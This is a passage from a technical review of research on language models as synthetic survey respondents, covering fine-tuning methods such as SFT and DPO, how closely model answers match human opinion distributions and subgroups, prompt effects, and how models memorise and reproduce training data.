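The other remedy, prior mixing, replaces a random share of one model's answers with another's. Ziaei replaced 5% of the fine-tuned Tulu model's answers with answers from Qwen 3.5 9B, which had not been trained on survey data. Ziaei calls Qwen "unaligned", but it is also an instruction-tuned model. On test data not used to choose the percentage, the ratio of standard deviations rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and Nigeria's rose from 0.13 to 0.36. The Wasserstein-1 distance fell from 0.54 to 0.51, but accuracy dropped from 58.3% to 57.0%.

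A larger share of Qwen answers would have added more spread, although Ziaei takes the remaining gap as a sign that mixing can't recover the rest. On the data used to choose the percentage, a half-and-half mixture had 0.98 times the human spread. But it was further from the human answers than the Tulu model alone (0.70 against 0.60), because its disagreement was distributed differently from people's.

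### Why the two studies differ

Ziaei's SFT and DPO runs used 100,000 examples each, far more than the roughly 3,000 that Skobelev and colleagues needed, so a shortage of data does not explain Ziaei's results.

How the researchers read the answers explains part of the difference. Suppose a model had learned perfectly how people with the same persona split. Skobelev and colleagues would see the split in the probabilities, but Ziaei's main test would not show it, because at temperature 0 a model gives only its most likely answer. This could account for much of the spread missing from Ziaei's SFT model, which Ziaei left out of the temperature tests. It can't account for the missing spread in the DPO models, which were nearly as uniform at temperature 1 as at 0.

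For those, the training method is a more likely cause. Suppose again that 60% of people with some persona say yes and 40% say no. Yes then wins 60% of the DPO pairs. The DPO loss is lowest when the model's odds of yes, compared with those of the starting model, have grown by a factor of

(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is a setting that controls how strongly training holds the model to its starting point. Ziaei used β = 0.05, so the factor is 1.5²⁰, or about 3,300. A model that started at even odds would end up saying yes 99.97% of the time. With β = 1 it would have ended at 60%. Ziaei's models made only one pass through the data and may have stopped well short of this optimum, but more data would have taken them towards unanimity.

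Cross-entropy is lowest when a model reproduces the full distribution of answers. Training that minimises squared error leads a model to the mean answer for each persona, an effect that Ziaei suggests comes from cross-entropy. The models that lost the most spread were not trained with cross-entropy.

The test questions also differed. Skobelev and colleagues tested their models on the same questions they had trained them on, so a model could learn from the training data how people's answers to each question were divided. Ziaei's models had to predict answers to six new questions from answers to 15 old ones. Two of the new questions count toward the value scores described in the personas, which should have made those two easier to predict. Without them, the Tulu model's ratio of standard deviations was even lower, at 0.43.

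The effect of model size is hard to separate from other differences between the studies, since Skobelev and colleagues used models of at most 4 billion parameters and Ziaei used models of at least 9 billion. Ziaei's 9-billion and 70-billion models both lost spread under DPO, but Ziaei did not run plain SFT on survey data at 70 billion. Ziaei's learning rate for SFT, which sets the size of each adjustment, was also a tenth of the other team's.

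None of this explains the gap between countries. Before survey training, the Tulu model kept much more of the spread in five Western countries (0.86) than in the other seven (0.49), and DPO lowered these figures to 0.76 and 0.33. The Qwen model had almost no gap. Skobelev and colleagues report medians across all 22 countries, which could hide a similar gap. Sampling Ziaei's SFT model at temperature 1 on both the old and the new questions would show how much of the disagreement between the studies comes from the training method and how much from the questions being new.

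### New questions and new groups

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained four base models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel and tested them on new questions. Each training example gave the share of a demographic group that chose each option, rather than a preference pair or a single top answer. Training minimised the KL divergence between these shares and the model's probabilities.

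On Pew questions about new topics, the Wasserstein distance between people's answers and those of the largest model, Llama-3-70B, fell from 0.138 with the best prompt to 0.094 after training. On the GSS, which a different institution runs, it fell from 0.160 to 0.096. Fresh samples of the same respondents would differ from the originals by only about 0.03. Measured against that level, training closed roughly two fifths of the gap on the new topics and half of it on the GSS. Training can therefore bring a model of this size closer to a population on questions it has never seen, but still well short of a match.

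More training data would improve the match only slowly. Three smaller models achieved 72% to 78% of their total improvement with a quarter of the training set. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that one of them, Mistral-7B, would need 25 times the full set to reach a distance of 0.07, still more than twice the human benchmark.

New groups were easier to predict than new questions. Llama-2-7B's training data had no answers broken down by age, yet fine-tuning closed 44.7% of its gap for age groups, compared with an average of 46.7% for the groups in the data. To test whether the model had learned only what Americans in general think, the researchers asked it to answer as people with one level of education and compared its answers with those of people at other levels. The match got worse as the levels got further apart, as it does between real groups. The model did not show this pattern before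 fine-tuning.

In *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models on national results from two global surveys. Their method beat the alternatives on questions, countries and a survey that were not in the training data, but even the best models were inaccurate, especially on new questions.

How well a fine-tuned model predicts people's answers depends a great deal on how new the question is to it. For *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues collected 2.9 million answers from about 400,000 participants in 210 American experiments. In a typical experiment, participants read one of several texts, known as conditions, and then answer questions about outcomes such as their trust in government. The researchers could therefore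 leave a condition, an outcome question or a whole experiment out of training. The table gives the Wasserstein distances between Llama 3 8B's predictions and the real answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. The last column gives the distance between the real answers and a random resample of them, which shows how much difference chance alone makes.

| New to the model | Before training | After SFT | Resampled people |
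|---|---|---|---|
| A condition in a familiar experiment | 0.219 | 0.077 | 0.090 |
| An outcome question in a familiar experiment | 0.224 | 0.125 | 0.086 |
| A whole experiment | 0.219 | 0.153 | 0.125 |

Before training, the model did worse in all three tests than an even spread of answers over the scale. After training, it predicted people's answers under new conditions as well as another sample of people might. Its training data included answers to the same outcome questions under other conditions, so it mostly had to predict how a different text would shift those answers.

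Kolluri and colleagues also compared SFT with DPO. On entirely new experiments, SFT reduced Qwen2.5-14B's distance from the distribution of answers from 0.205 to 0.151, while DPO reduced it to 0.181. But SFT lowered the model's accuracy about individuals from 72.9% to 69.5%, and DPO raised it to 74.0%, on a measure that gives partial credit for near misses. This fits the calculation for DPO, because favouring the most likely answer improves individual predictions but distorts the distribution. In Ziaei's results, however, the DPO version of Qwen came closer to the distribution than the SFT version. Taking only the top answers may have put the SFT model at a disadvantage there, since it discards any variety the model has learned.

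Training on some groups can also make a model worse for others. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) compared a Polish model's answers about how important God is in people's lives with those of 63 demographic groups in the United States, Slovakia and China. The five groups that the model, Bielik-11B, matched worst were all American. The researchers then trained it on those groups' answers to 236 other questions, none about religion. Its average distance from the five groups fell by 16.8%, but its five worst matches were now all groups of older Chinese people.

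Czolgowski and Iyasele's training data may have contributed, because they used only each group's most common answer to a question as the target. A model that learned these targets perfectly would predict the same answer for every member of a group. Kolluri and colleagues trained on individual answers from a much wider range of people. They found improvements across demographic groups and a 10.6% smaller gap between the best-matched and worst-matched groups.

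### Learning from a small pilot

Researchers often survey a small pilot sample before paying for a full study, and a model that could predict the remaining answers would save them a lot of money. Kolluri and colleagues found that adding participants brought little further benefit once their models had been trained on about 10% of the people in each experiment. This finding may not apply to a researcher with a single pilot, because the models learned from 170 experiments at once, with roughly 1,900 participants in each.

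*Beyond the Mean* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a Korean survey from May 2020 in which 1,466 people rated the accuracy of 36 claims about COVID-19, half of them false. A random 5% of the respondents (74 people) served as the pilot, and the models had to predict the other 1,392. Each person's discernment score was their average rating of the true claims minus their average rating of the false ones.

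Ordinary LoRA fine-tuning of Qwen3-8B did poorly. The distance between the predicted and real distributions of discernment was 0.63, compared with 0.72 for prompting a model with no examples and 0.23 for putting five pilot respondents in the prompt. Seventy-four people rating 36 claims supply at most 2,664 answers. Skobelev and colleagues found that training on a number of answers in this range could still leave the variety in a model's answers far from the variety in people's.

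Choi and colleagues then added a small output network that chose directly among the four ratings and "have not seen it", instead of having the model write its answer as text. This reduced the distance to 0.17, the lowest of any method they tried. Both versions' results come from a single training run and the same 74 people, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

Even this model was of limited use for predicting individuals. The correlation between its predictions and people's actual discernment was 0.37, which accounts for about 14% of the variation between people. It also did less well for some groups. The researchers scored how closely it reproduced the links between discernment and traits such as education or open-mindedness, with 1 being perfect agreement. It scored 0.85 for the whole sample but 0.40 for conservatives, though there were only 215 of them and the 95% interval for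 their score runs from 0 to 0.65.

It is also hard to use the same pilot both to fine-tune a model and to correct its averages. One way to correct them is to measure the model's errors on the pilot and subtract them from its predictions for everyone else. This helped the most biased of the prompted models. But a model fine-tuned on the pilot may have memorised those answers, and its errors there will then be much smaller than its errors on everyone else.

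### Traces of the pretraining population

Fine-tuning adjusts a model that has already learned from a much larger population, and the earlier learning dominates when there is little fine-tuning data. Three of the four models that Skobelev and colleagues trained on surveys stayed close to their original collision ratios at the smallest sample sizes. Errors in survey answers are hard to trace to one population or the other, because a wrong percentage looks the same whatever its source. They are easier to trace when a model is trained on historical writing, because some ideas in its output could not have come from the period.

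Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini on about 2,000 passages from books published between 1905 and 1914. They used a second model to estimate, from style, when the fine-tuned model's passages were written. The estimated dates were almost the same as those for real passages from the period, with a divergence of 0.002, where 0 is a perfect match. The larger GPT-4o, given only an instruction and an example passage, scored 0.310, and most of its writing seemed to come from the twenty-first century. Giving it 20 examples did not help.

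Human readers were harder to fool. Underwood and colleagues chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently. One was an encyclopedia entry on Alsace, then part of Germany, and another was on beriberi, which many doctors then blamed on a fungus rather than a poor diet. They wrote a question to go with each passage, fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on the pairs, and tested it only on questions it had not seen. Expert readers then saw four answers to a question and had to pick the only real one.

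Readers chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30%, ordinary GPT-4o's 10%, and ordinary GPT-4o-mini's 4%. If they had been unable to tell the fine-tuned model's answers from the period's own writing, they would have chosen the two about equally often. In an earlier test, experts judged 80% of the fine-tuned model's answers plausible for 1914, but they found the task difficult and often had to look things up.

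The readers may have noticed modern knowledge and attitudes left over from pretraining, or ordinary weaknesses in the writing of a small model with only about 200 training examples. A model without modern pretraining would help separate the two. The researchers had one, GPT-1914, which was trained only on books published between 1880 and 1914 and so cannot have picked up later ideas. Its style matched the period almost as well as the fine-tuned model's (0.006). But it was much smaller than the other models and often incoherent, and the test with human readers did not include it.

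## How far are general-purpose chat models from public opinion?

Most people who use synthetic respondents give an ordinary chat model a persona prompt and count its answers, without fine-tuning it. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* calls this practice typical. Nobody has trained such a model to match the survey in question, although its pretraining text may have included the results. The best models now estimate a national result about as accurately as a random sample of a few dozen people would. When they answer as individual people, their estimates for particular groups are often much less accurate.

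### From GPT-3 to ChatGPT

The political scientist Lisa Argyle and her colleagues started the practice in 2023 with the paper *Out of One, Many*. They described real participants in the American National Election Studies to GPT-3, an early OpenAI base model, and had it predict how each person voted. *AI-generated survey data*, an online review of this research, reports correlations of 0.90 to 0.94 between predicted and actual votes in the elections from 2012 to 2020. It also reports that the method failed for independents, which is not very surprising, because a person's party largely predicts their vote and independents have no party to include in the description.

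Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, repeated the exercise with ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo. They based their personas on participants in the 2016 and 2020 election studies and asked the model to rate its feelings towards social and political groups. Its average ratings were close to people's. However, social scientists usually also want to know how much a trait such as age or religion changes an answer when the other traits stay the same, which they estimate with regression coefficients. According to *AI-generated survey data*, 48% of the coefficients from the synthetic answers were wrong, and some had the wrong sign. Small changes in wording also changed the model's answers, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

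### How many people is a model worth?

Both of those models are long out of date. The broadest test of recent ones is by Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, who measured sixteen models from six developers. Eleven were GPT and Claude models, and five were open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. The researchers described a population to each model, gave it a question and asked what percentage would choose each option. (For the three smallest models, they used the probabilities of the options instead.)

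They then worked out how many randomly chosen people would have been equally accurate. If a share p(a) of the population gives answer a, the expected squared error of a sample of n people is V/n, where

V = Σ p(a) [1 − p(a)]

For a population that splits 60 to 40, V is 0.48. A model that estimates 70 to 30 has a squared error of 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, so it is worth 0.48 / 0.02 = 24 respondents. A model 20 points off is worth only 6, and one 7 points off is worth about 49. Bang and colleagues average V and the squared error over many questions before dividing, so a model's worth describes its typical performance, and the model may do better or worse on any single question.

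The first set had 961 questions from seven survey programmes in many countries.

| Source of the estimate | Worth in respondents |
|---|---|
| The same share for every option | 4 |
| The five open models | 6 to 8 |
| The average real answer to other questions with the same options | 8 |
| Another population's real answer to the same question | 10 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 21 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 23 |
| All sixteen models combined | 25 |

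Another country's answer therefore predicts what a country thinks better than any of the open models does. The best model overall is clearly more accurate than another country's answer, but only about as accurate as a survey of 23 people, which is too small for a pollster to publish.

The models may have memorised some of these survey results. Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 345 respondents on 21 questions from the General Social Survey, which researchers cite very often, but between 13 and 79 on the other six programmes. Bang and colleagues therefore collected 250 more questions from polls that nine pollsters conducted in October and early November 2026, after developers had finished training every model in the test. The models were worth between 7 and 49 respondents on these questions, and their ranking hardly changed. They did better than on the older questions mainly because most of the new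 polls came from the United States and Western Europe, where every model is more accurate. On the African and Latin American surveys, and on a third collection of questions from around the world, even the best model was worth only 13 to 17 respondents.

The errors are also uneven. The best model's error was below its own average on three quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of the questions produced half of its total squared error. A user can't identify those questions by asking a second model, because when the best model was more than five percentage points off, the second-best model was off in the same direction 93% of the time. This is why combining all sixteen models adds so little. Bang and colleagues suggest that the models, which had no web search in this test, all draw on much the same public record and so miss the same things.

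Elections are another way to test models against answers they can't have seen. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared synthetic survey data with the results of 14 races. The root-mean-square error in the margin between the two parties, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the synthetic data and 6.4 for polling averages from the same day. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in this result, and 14 races is a small sample. Polling averages are also a demanding comparison because they combine many polls, so the model did fairly well to have an error less than two points larger.

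### Errors that cancel in the total

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center published *Silicon Samples and Synthetic Surveys* (Smith and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether digital twins could reproduce the results of a high-quality poll. Each digital twin is a synthetic respondent that copies the profile of one real person. The twins estimated public opinion poorly and were especially inaccurate for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults. They also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to the report's chapter *AI survey samples poorly replicate human public opinion*.

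Those last two faults can have the same cause. Suppose a country has two groups of equal size, and 60% of one group and 40% of the other support a policy. A model that gives every person their group's more common answer will report 100% support in the first group and none in the second. Each group now looks unanimous, and the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 100. The national figure is still correct at 50%, so someone who checks only the total will not notice that the figure for each group is wrong by 40 points.

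Real errors don't cancel this neatly, and Pew's twins also got the overall results wrong. But other tests show the same pattern in a milder form. In Verasight's first experiment, summarised in *Synthetic Sampling Report IV* (Morris and Leff, 2026), synthetic answers to common political questions came within four points of the real totals, but the average error for subgroups was 10 points, and it reached 30 for the smallest ones. Verasight's *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* describes errors of about 15 points for Hispanic and Black respondents, and a model that labelled about a fifth of the people who disapproved of President Trump as supporters.

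Some of the error in the smallest subgroups comes from sampling error in the human surveys. If a survey has only 25 people from an evenly divided group, chance alone will typically move the group's result by 10 points. An average error of 10 points across all subgroups is harder to explain this way. Pew and Verasight are not disinterested judges of a technology that could replace their surveys, so it helps that academic researchers have tested subgroups too.

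Bang and colleagues took 246 questions from a weekly American poll by *The Economist* and YouGov, with results for twenty groups defined by traits such as party, ideology and 2024 vote. They subtracted the error expected from the size of each group's sample. The strongest model was as accurate for a group as a random sample of 27 of its members, not much below the 31 respondents that Claude Fable 5.2 matched for the whole population. Using the national result for every group was as accurate as sampling 15 members. On a question that splits a group 60 to 40, the error is about 9 points for the model and 13 for the national result. The best model therefore captures some of the differences between groups, but the national result alone is not much less accurate.

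When the researchers put the national result in the prompt, the same model's worth rose from 27 to 163, equivalent to an error of about 4 points. Evidently, the model was much better at estimating how each group differs from the country than at estimating the national result itself.

This result is better for subgroups than Pew's or Verasight's, possibly in part because of the method. Bang and colleagues asked for a group's percentages directly. A digital twin answers as one person, and if each twin gives the most likely answer for its profile, the combined answers exaggerate the group's most common views. The studies also used different models and questions, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to role-play.

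### The right mean with the wrong spread

The noodle study by Moon and colleagues compared averages as well as whole distributions. Its 2010 data were never published, so a model is unlikely to have seen them. The 52 participants, all in their twenties, chose a brand under each promotion and said whether they would buy noodles at all and how many packs.

The researchers compared ten models with two crude predictors of the number of packs people would buy, both built from the participants' own answers. One predicted the same overall distribution of answers under every promotion. The other assumed that, under each promotion, everybody would buy exactly the average number for that promotion.

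| Predictor | Average error in the mean (packs) | Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.73 | 1.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.90 | 1.97 |
| Same human distribution every time | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| Everyone buys the average | 0 | 2.67 |

Of the ten models, Qwen3-VL-8B had the most accurate means, but three others came closer to the distribution of people's answers. Its means were off by less than a pack, but its answers would have had to move by an average of 1.81 packs to match that distribution. No model beat the predictor that ignored the promotions.

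That predictor had a large advantage because it used the real answers, which a researcher who hasn't run the survey wouldn't have. The promotions also had little effect on what people bought, so ignoring them added little error. The exact distances may not be reliable. A Wasserstein distance can never be smaller than the difference between the two means, but for two of the ten models the reported distance is smaller than the reported error in the mean, so the two columns can't both come from the same set of answers.

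The models did much better at predicting brands. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was 0.014 away from the participants' choices, compared with 0.074 for always predicting the overall brand shares. Moon and colleagues think the models may have learned from their training data how promotions affect shoppers. The prompts also helped, because each persona included that person's own preferences, such as 50% for one brand, 30% for another and 20% for the third. The prompts contained less information about whether people would buy noodles at all, and four of the ten models predicted a purchase every time.

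### Where ordinary models do well

Several tests are more favourable. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI synthetic audience matches human polling in study*, reports on research led by the London School of Economics and New York University. The research compared one company's synthetic audience with seven online sampling services, using answers from 7,755 people in the United Kingdom, and found that the synthetic results closely matched the human ones. This shows that a good commercial system can produce results similar to those of the online panels that market researchers already buy. These panels have their own errors, so a system that matches them may still misrepresent public opinion.

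Models can also reproduce patterns in people's judgement that experts would not expect. In *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025), the law professor Yonathan Arbel used language models to repeat three published experiments on how ordinary people apply legal ideas such as negligence and consent. Law textbooks often explain negligence as a matter of weighing the cost of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Ordinary people care more about whether the precaution is customary, and the models' answers showed the same pattern. This could help a court that wants to know what the public considers reasonable. However, a model can get the direction of an effect right and still be wrong about how many people hold each view, and its training data may have included descriptions of the original experiments.

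*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) avoids the second problem because its researchers recorded their predictions before collecting the answers. They asked simulated residents 22 questions about subjects such as housing and walking. The model ranked the questions by their average answer fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71, which could help a researcher find questions that nearly everyone will answer the same way. But the averages could be far off. The simulated residents reported walking a few times a week, while the real ones reported walking only a few times in the past month. The simulated residents also agreed with one another more than real people do.

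Predicting individuals is harder still. But people don't always repeat their own answers, so models are closer to the limit than their raw accuracy suggests. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built digital twins of more than 2,000 people from their answers to over 500 questions. The twins answered new questions correctly 72% of the time, which is 88% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers. However, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects the project tested.

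### Does the gap come from how researchers ask?

A poor match may come from the questionnaire rather than the model. Suppose a model has no opinion on a question with four options and always picks the one labelled A. If the options stay in a fixed order, its answers look unanimous. If researchers shuffle the options and pool the answers, each option gets 25% and the model looks like an evenly divided public.

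In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2024), Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Moritz Hardt and Celestine Mendler-Dünner gave dozens of models questions from a US Census Bureau survey. The models' answers depended heavily on the order and labels of the options. When the researchers randomised the order, the answers split almost evenly among the options, whatever the size of the model. A model that answers this way will appear to represent whichever group is most evenly divided, so some early findings about whose opinions models share may be artefacts of the method.

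Recent models predict public opinion better than an even split does. In the test by Bang and colleagues, giving every option the same share was worth 4 respondents, while the best model was worth 23. But most of the models they tested stated percentages instead of picking a letter, so we can't tell from this result whether newer models have stopped favouring the letter A.

Researchers also have two main ways to read a model's answer. They can look up the probability that the model gives to each option, or have the model state the probabilities in words. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the two methods and shows that, for the same group and question, they can disagree even about which answer is the most common. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) looked up the probabilities in open models. The numbered options held 99.7% of the probability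 on average, so ignoring everything else the models might have written lost very little. For GPT-6.1 Sol, the paper had to rely on written answers.

Changing the prompt helps only somewhat. Moon and colleagues got closer to people's choices when they presented each persona as a structured list of traits instead of a prose description (an average distance of 0.237, down from 0.283). Asking the models to reason before answering made the match worse, perhaps because the final answer rarely departs from the one the reasoning supports. Bang and colleagues found that rewording their prompts made little difference and that simulating sixteen separate people was not consistently better than asking for percentages. Asking one question at a time instead of twenty improved two Claude models by 9% to 14% but did not improve the GPT models.

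Giving the model more information about each person helps more. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of methods, describes a study of 1,052 American adults in which a model that had only people's demographic traits predicted 60.4% of their answers to the General Social Survey. When it also had interviews and other survey answers, it predicted 72.8%. People who took the survey twice gave the same answer 79.5% of the time. But somebody has to conduct the interviews, and if a person has already answered a very similar question in one, the model is looking up the answer rather than predicting it. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) also reports that prompts that improve predictions for individuals can make the predicted distribution of answers less accurate.

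The largest improvements came from giving models real results from the same survey. Bang and colleagues explain why with a calculation. Suppose a model makes errors of equal size on two related questions, and the errors have a correlation of ρ. If the researchers know the true answer to one question, they can subtract the model's error there from its estimate for the other. For example, if a model overestimates one senator's approval by eight points, they lower its estimate for another senator by eight. The remaining squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the original, so the correction works better when the errors are more correlated. At ρ = 0.8 that is 0.4, which raises the model's worth by a factor of 2.5. Averaging two different models helps less as their errors become more correlated. At the same ρ, it leaves (1 + ρ)/2 = 0.9 of the squared error, a gain of only 11%.

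On the weekly poll questions, Claude Fable 5.2 was worth 31 respondents by itself. Adding twelve other models brought this to 33. Putting three real results from the same survey in its prompt brought it to 39, and half the survey brought it to 51. Recent results from other pollsters barely helped, which suggests that the model lacked information about this survey more than about the week's news.

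A researcher who already has a recent poll may have little need for the model. *The Economist* and YouGov had asked 44 of the questions twice within five weeks. On those questions, the earlier result alone was as informative as a sample of 286 respondents, while the models without any real answers were as informative as samples of between 18 and 86.

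## When does a model repeat single training examples instead of the overall pattern?

A model can memorize a text and reproduce it word for word, which researchers call regurgitation. If the text expresses an opinion, the model gives one writer's view instead of drawing on the mix of views in its training data.

A model can memorise its training texts and still be representative of them. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, compare real models with an imaginary one that has memorised all its training data and writes by picking a training text at random. If 60% of the training texts supported a policy, so would 60% of this model's output. Real models memorise some texts far more readily than others, which can distort their answers.

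### What makes a text easy to memorise

Each time a model trains on a text, that text's exact wording becomes more probable. The model learns the general pattern from all similar texts, but it learns a text's details only from copies of that text, so it rarely repeats a text it has seen only once. A text can recur in training because it appears on many web pages or because the model makes several passes over the same data. When Kandpal and colleagues doubled the number of passes, one model's output contained roughly three times as many passages from the training data.

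A distinctive context also makes memorisation easier. If a thousand people answer the same question about a new road, each in their own words, the loss is lowest when the model spreads its probability over all their answers. But if an opening sentence appears in only one text, the training population for that prompt is a single writer, and the loss is lowest when the model gives that writer's continuation a probability of 1.

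Larger models memorise more of their training examples. In *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith (2026) fine-tuned models for one pass on a million short passages from each of six sources. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 50 exactly, leaving out passages the model could already complete before fine-tuning. A model with 1.4 billion parameters memorised 0.015% of the passages from general web pages and 4.6% of those from the emails of the energy company Enron. In models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the rate grew as a power of the model's size, with exponents between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times as large memorises between 2.5 and 6.8 times as many passages.

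Much of what the models memorised from emails and chat logs was duplicated or templated text. The models also memorised some passages that had no duplicates. Borkar and colleagues could often identify these in advance using only the base model, partly from how easily it already predicted the passage. When they removed the passages most likely to be memorised before fine-tuning, the model memorised much less and performed almost as well.

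### Ten copies, a thousand repetitions

Kandpal and colleagues counted how often each 100-character passage appeared in a model's training data and how often the model wrote it. A passage with ten copies in the data appeared in the output about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. If the model had reproduced its data in proportion, the ratio would have been ten. The models were small by today's standards, with at most 1.5 billion parameters, but in all of them a passage's frequency in the output rose more than proportionally with its number of copies.

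Kandpal and colleagues do not settle on a reason. Part of it may be that a model repeats a passage only if it picks every token correctly, so the tokens' probabilities multiply. A passage of 100 characters has roughly 25 tokens. If a model gives each correct token a probability of 70%, it completes the passage about once in 7,500 attempts. With a moderate increase to 92% per token, it succeeds about once in eight attempts, which is more than 900 times as often.

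Suppose a training set contains 1,000 different answers to a question, each appearing once, and one more that appears ten times. The repeated answer makes up about 1% of the data. At the rate that Kandpal and colleagues measured, the model would recite it 1,000 times as often as each of the others, so it would make up half of the recited text.

Half of the recited text may be only a small part of the model's output. Only about one in 1,000 of the 100-character passages that Kandpal and colleagues examined was a copy of training data. At that rate, recitations of the copied answer would make up about one in 2,000 of the model's answers, well below the copied answer's 1% share of the data. The other 99.9% of answers would follow the general pattern, where the copied answer already counts as ten texts because training weights texts rather than people. Recitation therefore distorts a model's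 overall output only if it is much more common than this. It matters more for particular prompts, such as the opening words of a widely copied text.

Developers can reduce recitation by removing duplicates. A model trained on a web collection without long repeated passages reproduced about 20 times less of its training data than a model trained on the original collection. But removing duplicate short answers would be a mistake because it would hide which answer is most common. If 60 people answer yes and 40 answer no, only one yes and one no would remain. The developers of the web collection avoided this problem by removing only repeats of at least 50 tokens, which people seldom produce independently.

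### Repetition in a small fine-tuning set

Fine-tuning makes memorisation more likely because the datasets are small and developers often train on them several times. Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested how much repetition leads to memorisation. They added email addresses and phone numbers to a fine-tuning set, including each one 1, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 times, and trained four models on the set for three passes. They prompted each model with the text before an address or number and checked whether the model produced it.

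LLaMA-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B reproduced at least half of the items that had 10 copies, but fewer than half of those with 5. Gemma-3-1B, which is about the same size as the LLaMA model, needed 50 copies to reproduce at least half. VaultGemma-1B reproduced fewer than half even at 50. Google had pretrained VaultGemma with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training sequence can affect a model. This may have made it slower to memorise new data as well, but a comparison of four models cannot establish that.

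An email address is a good test of memorization because a model can hardly produce it from the general pattern alone. The thresholds may differ for opinions and for models with more than 2 billion parameters.

In survey fine-tuning, if a persona prompt fits only one respondent, a model can learn that person's answers without learning how similar people disagree. Skobelev and colleagues reduced this risk by describing broad demographic groups, so that the same prompt led to many different answers in the training data. Researchers can detect the problem by testing a model on people whose answers it has not seen. Repeating a small group's answers to give the group more weight increases the risk, since it makes each member's answers easier to memorise.

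### How much chat models copy in ordinary use

*Measuring Non-Adversarial Reproduction of Training Data in Large Language Models* (Aerni, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measures how much chat models repeat their training data in ordinary use, when most people are not trying to extract it. The researchers gave 3,696 ordinary writing tasks, such as a travel blog post about Rwanda, to 2024 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. The companies do not publish their training data, so the researchers searched ten terabytes of web text for matches to the models' output.

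On average, 8% to 15% of the models' text belonged to strings of at least 50 characters that also appeared online. Only about 2.5% of the answers contained a matching string of 100 characters, and only about 0.01% contained one of 1,000. In one of the longest cases, Claude 3 Opus reproduced 1,170 characters of a Wikipedia article about black holes.

Many of the shorter matches are stock phrases, such as "Just when we thought things couldn't get any worse". A model that writes this is following a very common pattern, not repeating one author. To see how much of the overlap came from memory, Aerni and colleagues asked models to write news articles about events from before and after the models' training data ended. The overlap was almost twice as high for the earlier events. The models could not have memorised coverage of the later events, so memorisation probably accounts for nearly half of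 the overlap for the earlier ones.

Explanatory texts overlapped with the web at least three times as much as creative ones, and the average overlap for encyclopedia entries was over 27%. Some of this overlap is harmless, because instructions such as how to remove a wheel nut can only be worded in a few ways.

People repeat existing text less than models do. Aerni and colleagues compared the models with people who had written stories, film reviews and explanations, and the median human text contained no string of 50 characters that matched existing text. But human film reviews averaged over 7% matching text, because a few reviewers had plagiarised. Of the 135 reviews that were at least 80% copied, 122 were copied from older reviews on the same site or elsewhere.

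Instructions not to copy reduced the overlap of the Llama 3.1 models from about 16% to 6%, but the models tested still occasionally produced copied strings of 600 to 700 characters. Changing the temperature made almost no difference, whereas a lower temperature increased copying in the small models that Kandpal and colleagues tested. Later fine-tuning can also make a chat model repeat text that it memorised in pretraining, according to earlier research cited by Aerni and colleagues.

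### When recall looks like agreement

A search for copied strings can't reveal memorised survey answers, because everyone chooses from the same few options. Regurgitation can make a model look more representative than it is. A model that has memorised a report that 62% of Americans support a policy can match the national result exactly without being able to predict unpublished results. This may be why Claude Fable 5.2 did so much better on the General Social Survey than on the other surveys that Bang and colleagues used.

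Two studies from 2026 looked for such memories directly. In August, *Plausible but Not Valid* reported a test of whether 37 models could recall the wording of the Lithuanian workplace questionnaires used in its audit. The researchers either asked for a question by its number or showed the model one question and asked for the next. They counted an answer as recall if no more than about 30% of its characters differed from the real wording.

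The model with the best recall managed this for only 4.7% of the questions, and 22 models never did. Many models replied that they did not know. Others invented a plausible Lithuanian question on the right subject, which suggests that they had learned what such questionnaires look like without memorising this one. Recall had almost no correlation (−0.04) with how closely a model's survey answers resembled people's.

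The test does not rule out some kinds of memory. The questionnaires are translations, and one model described the structure of an English version but failed to produce the Lithuanian text. A model may therefore have learned from the English questionnaires or from research that paraphrases them. Remembering a question is also different from remembering how people answered it.

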